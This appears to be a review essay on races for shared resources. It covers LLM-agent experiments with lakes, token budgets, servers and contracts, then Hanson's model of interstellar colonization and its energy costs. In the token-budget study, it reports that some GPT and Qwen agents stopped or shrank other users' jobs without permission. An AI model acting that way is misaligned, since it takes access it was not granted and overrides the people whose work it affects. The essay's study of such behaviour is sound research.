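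*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) describes an experiment in which agents can make binding rules. Five agents fish a lake whose stock doubles each round up to a limit. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and it starves and drops out permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover this. After fishing, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs, which may cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tests each program and previews its effects, then the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority applies automatically. Rehm ran each version of the experiment 40 times, using eight models, and counted how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

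| Lake | Sustainable catch (need: 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinking, with just enough overall | 32.5 by the end | 5% | 5% |
| Too small for five agents | 28 by the end | 0% | 2.5% |

Making laws hardly helped in the two poorer lakes, and even the improvement in the abundant lake is uncertain. After Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was about 21%.

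The smallest lake could still feed four agents, so expelling one in time could have saved the rest. Agents often proposed expulsions, but across all three lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim. To find out why, Rehm showed agents different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it on 8% of ballots when the preview named the victim, and on 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. As with American oil fields, there was a rule that would have prevented most of the loss, but its likely losers were easy to identify and it didn't win enough support.

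Letting the agents reason for longer raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, as did starting the group with a shared treasury of 100 units. Every group that survived with longer reasoning had expelled at least one member. Ten of the 11 groups that survived with a treasury kept all five members, since they could pass laws to share out the savings. Under Rehm's measure, a group can survive even if it expels members. Survival was 15% when one agent could pass laws alone, but that increase could be due to chance.

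### Larger groups and more complex agents

Hundreds of users' assistants drawing on one online service may have no way to talk to each other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of this kind in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write complete strategies in advance, some for users who care about the group and some for selfish users, and then to turn the strategies into code. Running the code takes little compute, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents. In their common-pool game, each agent chooses between restrained and intensive extraction in each of 20 rounds. If every agent extracts intensively, a full stock is gone after one round.

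Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. These users ended up with 91% of the possible welfare when they played in groups of four, and 15% in groups of 64. Small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of cooperators by chance. If half of all users prefer cooperative strategies, this happens in one in 16 groups of four. Those groups do well, so other users copy their members. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of cooperators, so selfish users nearly always have somebody to exploit.

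Large groups could still preserve the resource. When every agent used a cooperative strategy written by Claude or GPT, welfare was high at every group size. Competition between users reduced welfare. Agents could not communicate and saw only how many others held back, so they could not identify those that did not. The result is therefore most relevant to anonymous users of a shared service, and less relevant to a few large organisations that can watch one another.

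In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026), Johnson asks whether more sophisticated agents share better. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. Johnson compared simple agents with more elaborate groups that combined different models, learned from results and, in some versions, sensed which other agents resembled them. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the elaborate groups overloaded it more often than the simplest ones. When it could serve more than about 60% of the agents, the elaborate groups almost never overloaded it.

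The agents that learned or sensed others tended to form blocs whose members acted alike. A bloc of three overloads a resource with room for two but fits when there is room for five. With room for only one of seven agents, the most elaborate group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. The binomial formula gives about 26% for seven agents that each try independently with probability 1/7.

The comparison favours the simple agents, because Johnson built them to try with exactly this probability, while the others had to find the right average. All seven agents ran on models with at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, so "sophistication" here has little to do with the ability to plan. Johnson cites a separate test in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game than smaller models. The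 resource is a flow that returns in full every round, so these results show how agents crowd one another, but not whether they would save a stock.

### When agents leave resources unused

Groups of agents can also lose value by failing to act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has their own agent with a single agent that serves everyone. In one of the paper's four settings, four to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The budget is too small for all their jobs, so the agents have to decide which jobs matter most. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result, for two Anthropic models.

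| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to exchange messages | 7% | 2% |

These models are much stronger than those in the energy experiment, but separate agents still did far worse than a single agent. Overuse explains only part of the difference. As the Sonnet teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, though this tended to go with higher scores.

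Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy that left every user with an agent. When they added a team leader and told it to rank jobs by value, the teams of four and eight outperformed the single shared agent. In another setting, a clinic's appointment calendar, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above one shared agent's 84.3%. Much of the loss therefore came from poor organisation, which is easier to fix than a conflict of interest. The token budget also differs from the fuel tank because saving tokens beyond the morning earns nothing.

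A November 2026 experiment with even newer models shows a related failure. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two servers, one that could take six jobs a round and one that could take two. The larger server had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, the researchers told nine remaining agents that the larger server had just completed a job. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and had been told that a recovery would last, all nine chose the larger server in all 24 runs. It completed six jobs while the other server sat idle.

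An agent was certain to succeed at the idle server but had only a two-in-three chance at the crowded one, so choosing the crowded server was bad even for a selfish agent. The agents had received the same information and reasoned alike. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread out the requests and increased the number of completed jobs. Copies of one model may be unusually prone to this mistake. Their similarity might also help them cooperate, if each could count on the others to also decide to hold back, but the four identical agents in the energy experiment did not cooperate.

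### Stronger models and enforceable agreements

Some groups of capable models preserve a shared stock without talking. In Borah's experiment, four agents draw on a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. When all four had equal power, groups of GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o agents preserved the pool in all five of their runs. But the game makes restraint easy by rewarding it immediately. An agent earns $1 if it takes $3 from the pool, and 75 cents, as its share of what remains, if it leaves the $3 there. In the fuel-tank example, by contrast, an agent that saves fuel gains nothing until winter.

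Borah then made one agent a "king", who moves last and may take everything left. GPT-5 groups now lost the pool in every run, after fewer than four rounds on average, while GPT-4o groups still preserved it. Taking everything was a poor choice even for the king. If the other agents took nothing, a king could take $60 from a full pool every round and earn $35 each time, or $420 over the game. Taking all $120 at once would earn $40 and end the game. An agent that controls a resource will therefore not necessarily manage it as well as the sole owner in Scott's model.

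Ignorance of the rules does not fully explain these failures. In separate tests, six models chose the more profitable long-run strategy over taking as much as possible immediately at least 92% of the time. Some of the same models then emptied the pool within a round or two when they played as king, so a model may correctly answer a question about sustainable use and still not act on the answer.

The best evidence on enforceable agreements comes from simpler games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all would gain by cooperating. In single games with no way to make agreements, the recent models almost always acted selfishly, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

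The players could then agree on contracts. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns only 1 and cooperating against a defector earns 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In the experiment, each player proposed a contract, and they all voted to select one. With contracts, players achieved about 80% of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 7% without any arrangement. They achieved 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and at most 32% when they had new partners whose records they knew.

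Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users switch to the models that earn the most. With contracts, cooperation rose to nearly 100%. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, similar pressure destroyed cooperation in large groups. The games differ, but the contrast suggests that competition between AI agents doesn't have to favour reckless ones if agreements are binding.

These games have no stock that players can use up, and each has only two or three players, who all know one another's options. The experimenters' software also enforces every contract, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents on the open internet have no central authority above them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) finds that agents bargain poorly when their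 positions are unequal, as they were in many of the delayed agreements between oil companies.

### From 24 days to the long run

Each round in the energy experiment is one day and one night, and the whole run covers 24 days. At a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a benefit a year away is worth less than a hundred-millionth of the same benefit today. So even the ideal users who preserved the reserve were far too impatient to save anything for next year. They held back only because overuse would hurt them within weeks. The experiment's estimates of patience are therefore no basis for predicting whether an advanced AI would leave fuel untouched for a century.

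The experiment does show that agents can miss an advantage that is only days away, and such agents would be unlikely to save for the far future on their own. Better models may not have this weakness. Reid and colleagues say current agents struggle with long-term planning because nobody can check a plan right away and early mistakes build up. Longer reasoning helped Gemini in the energy experiment and the groups in Rehm's smallest lake. It did not help GPT or Grok, so progress is plausible but not guaranteed.

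Better planning should be enough to save a reserve like the battery, where even selfish users do best by holding back, but it would not help in the two-period example, where the agents already plan perfectly. More capable agents might recognise sooner that whatever they leave will go to a rival. Recent models are almost uniformly selfish in one-off dilemmas, which is some evidence for this, but their success with contracts suggests that they would also be better at negotiating a way out.

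Agents' instructions may matter more than any of this. In Rehm's experiment, changing a single sentence raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The results of every experiment depend on the goals its designers gave the agents. An owner who expects rivals to deploy aggressive agents has a reason to do the same, as the imitating users did in the study by Willis and colleagues. Patient models would therefore not prevent a race if their owners instructed them to win it.

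A closer test of the long-run worry would give strong models a nonrenewable stock that keeps gaining value for as long as they leave it alone. It would vary the number of agents and let only some groups make binding agreements. None of the experiments described here combines these features. In most of them, the resource renews itself up to a fixed limit, so agents lose little by using each round's new supply right away.

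## Hanson's model of a race to settle the stars

The agents that emptied the simulated lakes and batteries had to live with the result, but colonists spreading between the stars could use up one system and move on to the next. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), economist Robin Hanson asked how such colonists would behave if nobody could own a star system before reaching it. He argued that only those who put speed above everything else would remain at the frontier in the long run, whatever the first colonists had wanted. Hanson wrote the paper mainly to guide the search for aliens, but he also applied it to humanity's descendants. The model works the same way whether the colonists are people or AI agents.

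### The assumptions

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars, that hold useful matter and energy. A seed is a craft that can land at an oasis and start a colony. The colony builds up resources and launches seeds of its own towards oases farther out. The argument needs five assumptions:

- Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to the first seed that lands there, as under the rule of capture.
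- Colonists want different things, or their values can change over time.
- Each colony chooses its own strategy.
- Colonization takes many generations of fairly short hops.
- Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving.

### How selection works at the frontier

Let R be the resources that a colony can spend on seeds when it launches them, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The colony can build R/C seeds, so the average number that arrive is

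G = R / (C · A).

At the very front, every oasis ahead is still empty, so each seed that arrives founds a new colony.

If G were above 1 at the front, the colonies there would be multiplying. Some of them could then launch a little earlier or aim a little farther. They would have fewer surviving offspring, but their line would not die out, and it would pull ahead and claim the empty oases first. Other colonies could overtake them in the same way, until going any faster would make a line die out. This happens at G = 1, so at a stable frontier, an average of one of the seeds launched by each oasis survives.

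This can happen even if nobody wants to win. Colonists who spend resources on comfort, art or conservation travel a little more slowly, and eventually find that others already hold every good oasis ahead. Those who stay in front increasingly have what some writers call locust values, meaning that they care only about expanding and consuming as fast as possible.

Suppose, for example, that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that half of those remaining fail in each light-year, and that each takes one unit of resources to build. A colony has enough for 4 seeds after 10 years and 256 after 20. Its best materials then run out, and it doesn't have enough for 1,024 until year 40. With 256 seeds, it can aim 8 light-years away and expect one to arrive, because halving 256 eight times leaves one.

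| Launch after | Seeds | Distance at which one survives | Flight time | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 2 light-years | 4 years | 14% |
| 20 years | 256 | 8 light-years | 16 years | 22% |
| 40 years | 1,024 | 10 light-years | 20 years | 17% |

The fastest line launches after 20 years. In each generation, one seed produces 256, and only one of those survives the trip. If the seeds travelled only 7 light-years, two would survive and the line would double every generation, but its average speed would drop to about 21% of light speed.

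A line that used 1% of its resources for something other than seeds would be only 0.1% slower, but after 100,000 years it would be 22 light-years behind, or almost three jumps.

### Why frontier colonists leave so much behind

A colony at the front gains from waiting another year only if the extra seeds take it far enough to make up for the delay. In the example, each doubling of its resources lets it aim one light-year farther, which adds two years of flight. If its resources double m times in a year, waiting that year takes it m light-years farther but delays its arrival by 1 + 2m years. This beats an average speed of 22% of the speed of light only if m is above 0.4, which means growth of at least 32% a year. After year 20, the colony's resources would grow by only 7% a year, so it leaves. A secure owner who discounted the future at 3% a year would stay for the 7% growth.

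Hanson proves more generally that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, frontier colonists wait to launch until their growth has started to slow. He suggests that descendants of ours with such priorities would therefore not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slowed.

The colonists in Hanson's model save resources only to compete in the race. Hanson finds that in a steadily moving wave, they would wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept up with the front. They discount only returns that fall behind it. His 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* adds that colonists nearing a sparse region, such as the edge of the galaxy, would stay longer at each oasis and build up reserves.

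Better technology would not reduce the losses at the front. If seeds had half the failure rate per light-year, the colony in the example would need to launch only 16 to get one across 8 light-years, so it would be willing to spend up to 16 times as many resources on each. By the same reasoning, Hanson values a trillion ordinary seeds as highly as a million that are twice as penetrating. If the tougher seeds took no more resources to make, a frontier colony could send all 256 and aim 16 light-years away, and again only one would arrive. Colonization would speed up, but the colony would have no more resources than before, much as cheaper boats do not make the fishers in an open fishery richer.

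### Behind the frontier

Random setbacks keep pushing colonists off the front, and almost all of settled space eventually lies behind it. Colonists behind the front face the added risk that a seed will find its target occupied. If Q is the chance of finding an empty oasis, each colony founds G · Q new ones on average. In the model, each colony chooses how long to grow, how many seeds to send, and how far and how fast to send them. It does so to maximise the number of new colonies times the value of having a colony at that place and time, which is higher nearer the front.

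As colonists fall behind, they stay longer at each oasis, invest more in finding out which oases are still free, and settle for poorer ones. If the toughness of seeds is fixed, each generation launches more seeds than the last and sends them more slowly. The colonists increase in number but fall farther behind.

Even so, colonists never use everything. No colonist will stay if growth falls below a certain rate, and settlement stops before every oasis is occupied. For example, if each colony could produce at most 1,024 seeds and sent them to oases at random, a line of colonies could continue only while at least one oasis in 1,024 was free.

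The model therefore predicts that a race leaves behind large, quiet regions full of unused resources. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning tree trunks. He uses the model to explain why astronomers see so much idle matter and starlight. One survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light may take too long to give colonists an acceptable return. He acknowledges that there is nothing to explain if civilizations that expand into space are extremely rare. If a wave of colonization did pass this way, it should have left traces, such as debris from failed seeds, a shortage of whatever supports the fastest growth, and a distant wall of new colonies.

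### What the race burns

In Hanson's model, the race uses up whatever lets a colony grow fast and leaves most of the rest alone, so it destroys less of the cosmos's resources than the title of his paper suggests. When he announced the paper in March 1998, Hanson predicted in his summary many used-up oases and crashed seeds as well as large, almost lifeless regions. In a mailing-list message a year later, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) explained that resources behind the frontier are better described as useless for getting ahead than as used up. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for instance, a wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids but few comets.

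He also expected a second wave of colonists to live on what the first had left, perhaps followed by a third and a fourth, until long-lasting life filled every region. Much of the loss would then be a delay, although the materials that support fast growth would be gone for good. The delay could be long, since a second wave that started from the same place and moved at 79% of the speed would at any time have reached only about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

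The 2008 essay describes how settled regions could fill up sooner. When a colony launches its seeds, a few colonists might stay behind, develop what remains, and then send seeds to deserted oases nearby. Hanson considers this likely, because a line far behind the front can occasionally divert a tiny fraction of its resources without losing much ground. Even if this happened rarely, it would fill an empty region.

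Hanson also thinks these colonists could hold their oases indefinitely, because invading across interstellar distances would take so many resources. What happens in most of space would then depend on the values of the colonists who stayed. Selection for speed works only weakly against staying, so he regards those values as somewhat arbitrary. The race could therefore leave most matter unused, but that matter could still go to colonists whose goals nobody had chosen or would approve of.

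### Could colonists enforce ownership?

Hanson's essay also considers when an agreement to prevent the race would have to be in place. The decisive period, which he calls the "crucial era", begins when competitive colonization of other stars first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who breaks an agreement. This gets harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different values are far enough ahead, threats and rewards from around Earth no longer influence them.

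In the extreme case, a stable government makes every colonist keep one standard personality for a million years, and each colonist helps stop its neighbours and descendants from deviating. If colonists with that personality preferred to expand slowly, colonization would be slow. However, colonists who want to race would leave when growth slows, which is also when the centre becomes less able to punish them.

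Computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether enforcement had to be central. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion, he suggested that colonists in the same area could stigmatize the descendants of anyone who violated property rights and attack them on sight. Hanson replied that they would have to do the same to every seed that could not prove its ancestry, and that violators who stayed ahead might not care. Catching violators would also take a lot of resources, because the amount needed rises roughly exponentially with their lead. In the numerical example, each extra light-year in a jump doubles the number of seeds a colony must launch.

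Dai also pointed out that colonists with a common ancestry might control large areas and respect one another's claims. Hanson answered that the colonists in each area would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai (1998) then asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said that finding out would require a model. In his 2008 essay, Hanson moved somewhat closer to Dai's view, suggesting that intense competition could favour "threads" of colonists who cooperate closely, exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. This would reduce duplicated effort, but the threads would still race each other at the front.

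Dai thought that if rights were perfectly enforceable, colonists could divide up space before leaving home and each use their share as they liked. Hanson did not model this case, where behaviour would depend on owners' values that he had no way to predict.

### Were land races on Earth wasteful?

In that exchange, Hanson called colonists who slip ahead of the others "sooners", a name for people who sneaked onto land in Oklahoma before a land rush officially began. The American frontier offers some evidence of how much a race for unowned land wastes. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get public land almost free by living on and farming it.

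Suppose a plot of land will be worth $1,000 when a railway arrives in ten years, and farming it before then loses $100 a year. A buyer with secure title would leave it empty until the railway came. If the plot goes to whoever settles it first, people will compete by arriving earlier. A settler who arrives ten years early loses $1,000 by farming (ignoring interest), which is as much as the plot will be worth.

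Dai, who had learned from a professor that the Homestead Act caused a lot of waste in this way, raised the comparison in comments on Hanson's blog post *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk*. Hanson agreed that a race brings settlers too early, but added that early settlers also build infrastructure that makes life easier for those who come later, so without the race some might arrive too late. He wrote that economists accept that both effects exist but often find it hard to tell which is larger. His space model has little infrastructure or innovation for latecomers to share, so he thought the race made colonization too fast in that case.

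Research on Oklahoma, where people raced to claim surveyed plots, supports the idea that racing wastes resources. Bohanon and Coelho (1998) studied the rushes and a lottery that gave away other land there, and concluded that participants had dissipated some, if not all, of the benefit of free land. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* draws on more than 73,000 claims and finds that people raced faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper, as expected if they were spending the land's value on winning it. However, *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings* (2020) finds that historical accounts greatly overstate the number of participants.

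Racing for land may also have lasting effects. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* compares homesteads with land the government sold for cash between 1862 and 1940, and finds that homesteading has reduced modern land use. One possible reason is that early homesteaders hindered later development. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* finds lower property values, incomes and education today in areas more exposed to homesteading. Such harm could be worse in space if the first colonists at an oasis can keep it indefinitely.

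Allen and Leonard, however, argue in *Why the Rush?* that homesteading let the United States establish control of the frontier without military force, by bringing millions of people into specific areas. Hanson's colonists have no common government that could gain in this way.

### Testing the other assumptions

Dai and Hanson examined the ownership assumption most closely, but the model would also fail if a colony could not keep what it reached first. In the 1998 paper, Hanson ignores differences in the resources needed for defence. In the 2008 essay, he argues that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than the invader could gain, but allows that long-distance weapons might destroy one easily, in which case colonists might try harder to hide. If conquest took few resources, arriving first would be worth much less, and a slow but strong colonist could beat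 a fast one.

Selection also requires differences between colonies that persist from one generation to the next, and enough generations for those differences to matter. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it in jumps of 8 light-years would take 12,500 generations, which is enough. The initial differences can be small. Hanson thinks one or two colonists determined to win no matter what might be enough, given enough time. But if probes could reach most stars directly, there would be few generations for selection to act over, and if colonies copied their founders' goals perfectly, no new differences would arise.

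Human history suggests that colonists who fall behind might still catch up. Hanson concedes that people well behind a frontier have recently competed effectively with those on it, and he attributes this to economies of scale. He assumes that oases gain little from working together, so a large settled region has no such advantage. This assumption is plausible for heavy goods that would have to cross several light-years, but less so for inventions, which colonists could send by radio. The model avoids that problem only by assuming that nothing important is left to invent.

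In 2008, Hanson gave his model as a whole at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

Even if every assumption holds, the model does not estimate what fraction of all resources the race would destroy. R counts only the resources a colony can quickly turn into seeds, and the model does not relate R to the total resources in the oasis. Losing 255 of 256 seeds could mean burning half the matter in a star system or a billionth of it, and the frontier would move at the same speed. Hanson's essay also assumes that colonists cannot quickly reuse the resources they spend on the race. The size of the loss depends on physical facts the model does not specify, such as how much energy fast flight takes and how quickly anyone could use up a star.

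## How much a race across space would consume

Rivals racing to settle space could use up resources by accelerating probes, sending more of them than they need, and fighting over what the probes reach. Calculations made since Hanson's paper suggest that accelerating probes would by itself use very little, because physical limits soon stop extra energy from making the probes arrive earlier. How much rivals would use on extra probes and fighting is still in dispute.

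### The energy needed to reach every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that a civilization would need about six hours of the Sun's output, or 8 × 10³⁰ joules, to start settling every galaxy it could ever reach. (Space is expanding, so the farthest galaxies are receding too fast for anything launched now to catch them.) The energy needed is less than a ten-trillionth of what the Sun gives off over its lifetime of about 10 billion years.

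The figure is so low because the probes are tiny and copy themselves on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including an AI and arms for handling material. For comparison, an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still build an oak. A launcher at home accelerates the probe, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. Once it reaches a galaxy, it lands on a planet or asteroid, builds copies of itself and sends them to the other stars.

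More cautious assumptions raise the estimated consumption, but it remains small. According to the forum post *Relativistic Colonization*, launching every probe takes 11,000 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's most pessimistic case. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) assumes 50-tonne probes, made mostly of shielding, and sends 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy because so many would fail. Trillions of launches at 90% of the speed of light would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output for a few thousand years. That equals a few years of the Sun's full output, less than a billionth of what it will give off.

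A civilization without rivals would have little reason to hurry. *Preliminary Notes* estimates that the expansion of space puts roughly one galaxy a year out of reach, and that at least a billion are still reachable. If the civilization spent a thousand years developing better probes, it would therefore lose at most about a millionth of those galaxies. A civilization with rivals might lose whole galaxies to them by arriving slightly late.

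### What extra speed costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out how fast such rivals could make their probes go. Suppose a group owns a mass R, turns a fraction f of it into probes, and converts the rest into energy with perfect efficiency. Accelerating a mass m takes an energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This factor is close to 1 at everyday speeds and grows without limit as the speed v approaches c. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives

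(γ − 1) · f · R · c² = (1 − f) · R · c²,

so γ = 1/f and v = c · √(1 − f²). The table applies this to a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring braking and the expansion of space.

| Share of mass in probes | Lorentz factor | Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrival after light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 1% | 100 | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
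| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.99995% | 500 years |

Raising the factor from 10 to 100 takes ten times as many resources per probe and saves about 5 million years, or 0.5% of the travel time. The next tenfold increase saves less than 50,000 years.

Braking increases the energy needed to reach a given speed, because the launcher also has to accelerate the braking fuel. Sandberg calculates that a probe with a perfect engine must start out 3.7 times as heavy as its payload at a Lorentz factor of 2 and 19.9 times as heavy at a factor of 10. Once the launch energy is included, each kilogram of payload takes about 200 kilograms of matter at a factor of 10 and 20,000 at a factor of 100. A 30-gram replicator would need 600 kilograms at a factor of 100. Sending one to each of ten billion galaxies would use about as much matter as an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across contains.

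Fusion and fission engines would need far more fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion-powered probe carrying the same replicator would have to weigh 20 kilograms to stop from half the speed of light, 13.6 tonnes to stop from 80%, and 1.28 billion tonnes to stop from 99%. At the highest of these speeds, a racer with nothing better than fusion might burn an asteroid for every probe. With nuclear fission, stopping from 99% would take about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. Travelling this fast therefore uses little matter only if settlers have very good brakes, such as antimatter engines (3.2 kilograms from 99%) or magnetic sails that push against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

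Dust also limits how fast a probe can travel, though heavier probes can go faster. Sandberg compares the energy of a collision with the energy that holds the probe together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. By this measure, a one-kilogram probe could survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain only below about 63% of the speed of light. A 31-kilogram probe could survive it up to a Lorentz factor of 10, or about 99.5% of the speed of light.

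The thin gas between the stars also hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. At a Lorentz factor of 2, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the power of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron, at a factor of 12. A metre-long rod with a front face of one square centimetre could reach a factor of 96 before getting that hot. The gas between galaxies is much thinner, but every probe has to pass through the denser gas inside the galaxies it leaves and enters.

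Even a group that wanted to go far beyond these limits would not have to use much of the universe. Sandberg finds that launching the same probes at a Lorentz factor of 100 million would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as at a factor of 2. That region has 100 million times the volume, but one solar system can supply the launches at a factor of 2, and 100 million solar systems are about 0.04% of the Milky Way. He concludes that expanding faster takes very few resources compared with those the expansion can reach.

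At lower speeds, going faster greatly increases the volume a probe can reach. *Preliminary Notes* calculates that probes travelling at 10% of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can, compared with 72% at 90% of the speed of light and 97% at 99%. These figures probably overstate what a single launch can cover, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. According to Sandberg, a probe launched at half the speed of light travels about 4 billion light-years before this stops it, but 7.5 billion if it pauses every billion years to speed up again. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, finds that fast expanders come to dominate the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones. So competition would push settlers towards very high speeds, but they could reach those speeds without using much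 energy or matter.

A group can sometimes win a race to a distant target by gathering resources before heading there. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years for the direct trip, but it can arrive in 214 if it first spends some years gathering resources from nearby stars. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40.

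A probe that launches later with better technology can also arrive sooner. On a trip of a billion light-years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the probe's speed by just a billionth of the speed of light. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might therefore wait until their technology stops improving. But if both wait that long, the richer group wins, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

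### A dispute about ships and wars

Cutting travel time by 0.5% can still be worth a lot to one side, because the first probe to arrive may claim an entire galaxy. If two evenly matched groups could always go slightly faster by using slightly more resources, each would keep trying to outpace the other until the galaxy was hardly worth winning. Limits on speed stop this escalation, but Sandberg notes that rivals who have reached the limit can still improve their chances by sending more probes. In principle, this could use up any amount of resources.

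Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson's model in the 1990s, returned to the subject in a LessWrong discussion of his post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that settlers who made no agreement would use only a small fraction of their resources, since a tiny share is enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to maximum speed. He said he was not very confident and had not looked into it seriously. Dai agreed that increasing speed eventually stops being useful, but replied that rivals could instead send more colony ships and warships to escort them.

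In the same discussion, philosopher Toby Ord said he had once thought an uncoordinated race would probably waste most of a galaxy's resources, but had since lowered his estimate of the chance to around 30%. He argued that higher speeds bring little benefit and need more shielding, and that it is hard to use up a star's long-term energy quickly. But he said a battle of numbers over each new star system might still be very wasteful, and he saw no strong argument yet for either side.

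Dai illustrated his view with a simple contest. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. If they spend amounts a and b of what they own, A wins a fraction a/(a + b) of the second galaxy and ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

Each extra unit A burns wins it new territory at the rate b/(a + b)². The territory won by the last unit equals the unit burned, for both players, when each burns 0.25 of a galaxy. Each then finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had divided the second galaxy peacefully. Together they burn half of the first galaxy, or a quarter of the total.

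The result depends on how strongly effort decides the outcome. Suppose that n equal rivals compete for a prize V, and that a rival who spends twice as much as another wins 2 to the power r times as much. In Dai's example, r is 1. If r is 0.1, spending twice as much wins only 7% more. In general, the rivals together spend

r · V · (n − 1)/n.

This holds as long as the rivals have enough resources and r is no greater than n/(n − 1). At that limit, they spend as much as the whole prize. The table shows what share of everything is lost when the prize is as large as the stock the rivals start with.

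| r | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.45% |

The loss less than doubles when the number of rivals rises from two to ten, but it falls by a factor of 100 when r drops from 1 to 0.01. Greenblatt and Dai disagree mainly about r. It is close to zero if a small fleet at top speed already gets its owner nearly everything available, but it could be near 1 if each additional ship adds to the owner's share.

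### How much does extra effort win?

Both values of r are plausible, depending on what the probes are sent to claim. Suppose two groups send many equally fast probes to the same star, random delays decide which probe arrives first, and the first to arrive takes the star. Every probe that survives the trip is equally likely to be first, so a group with twice as many surviving probes as its rival is twice as likely to win. In this case r is exactly 1, and the two rivals together would be willing to spend half the star's value to win it.

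By contrast, a contest for a whole galaxy could use up very little of its value. Suppose the two groups land on opposite sides of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, then spread towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If their colonies double in number every year at first, landing twice as many probes gives a head start of about one year. This moves the final border by half a light-year, or 0.0005% of the galaxy's width. r is then only about 0.00003, and the two groups would use up little more than 0.001% of the galaxy's value in the race.

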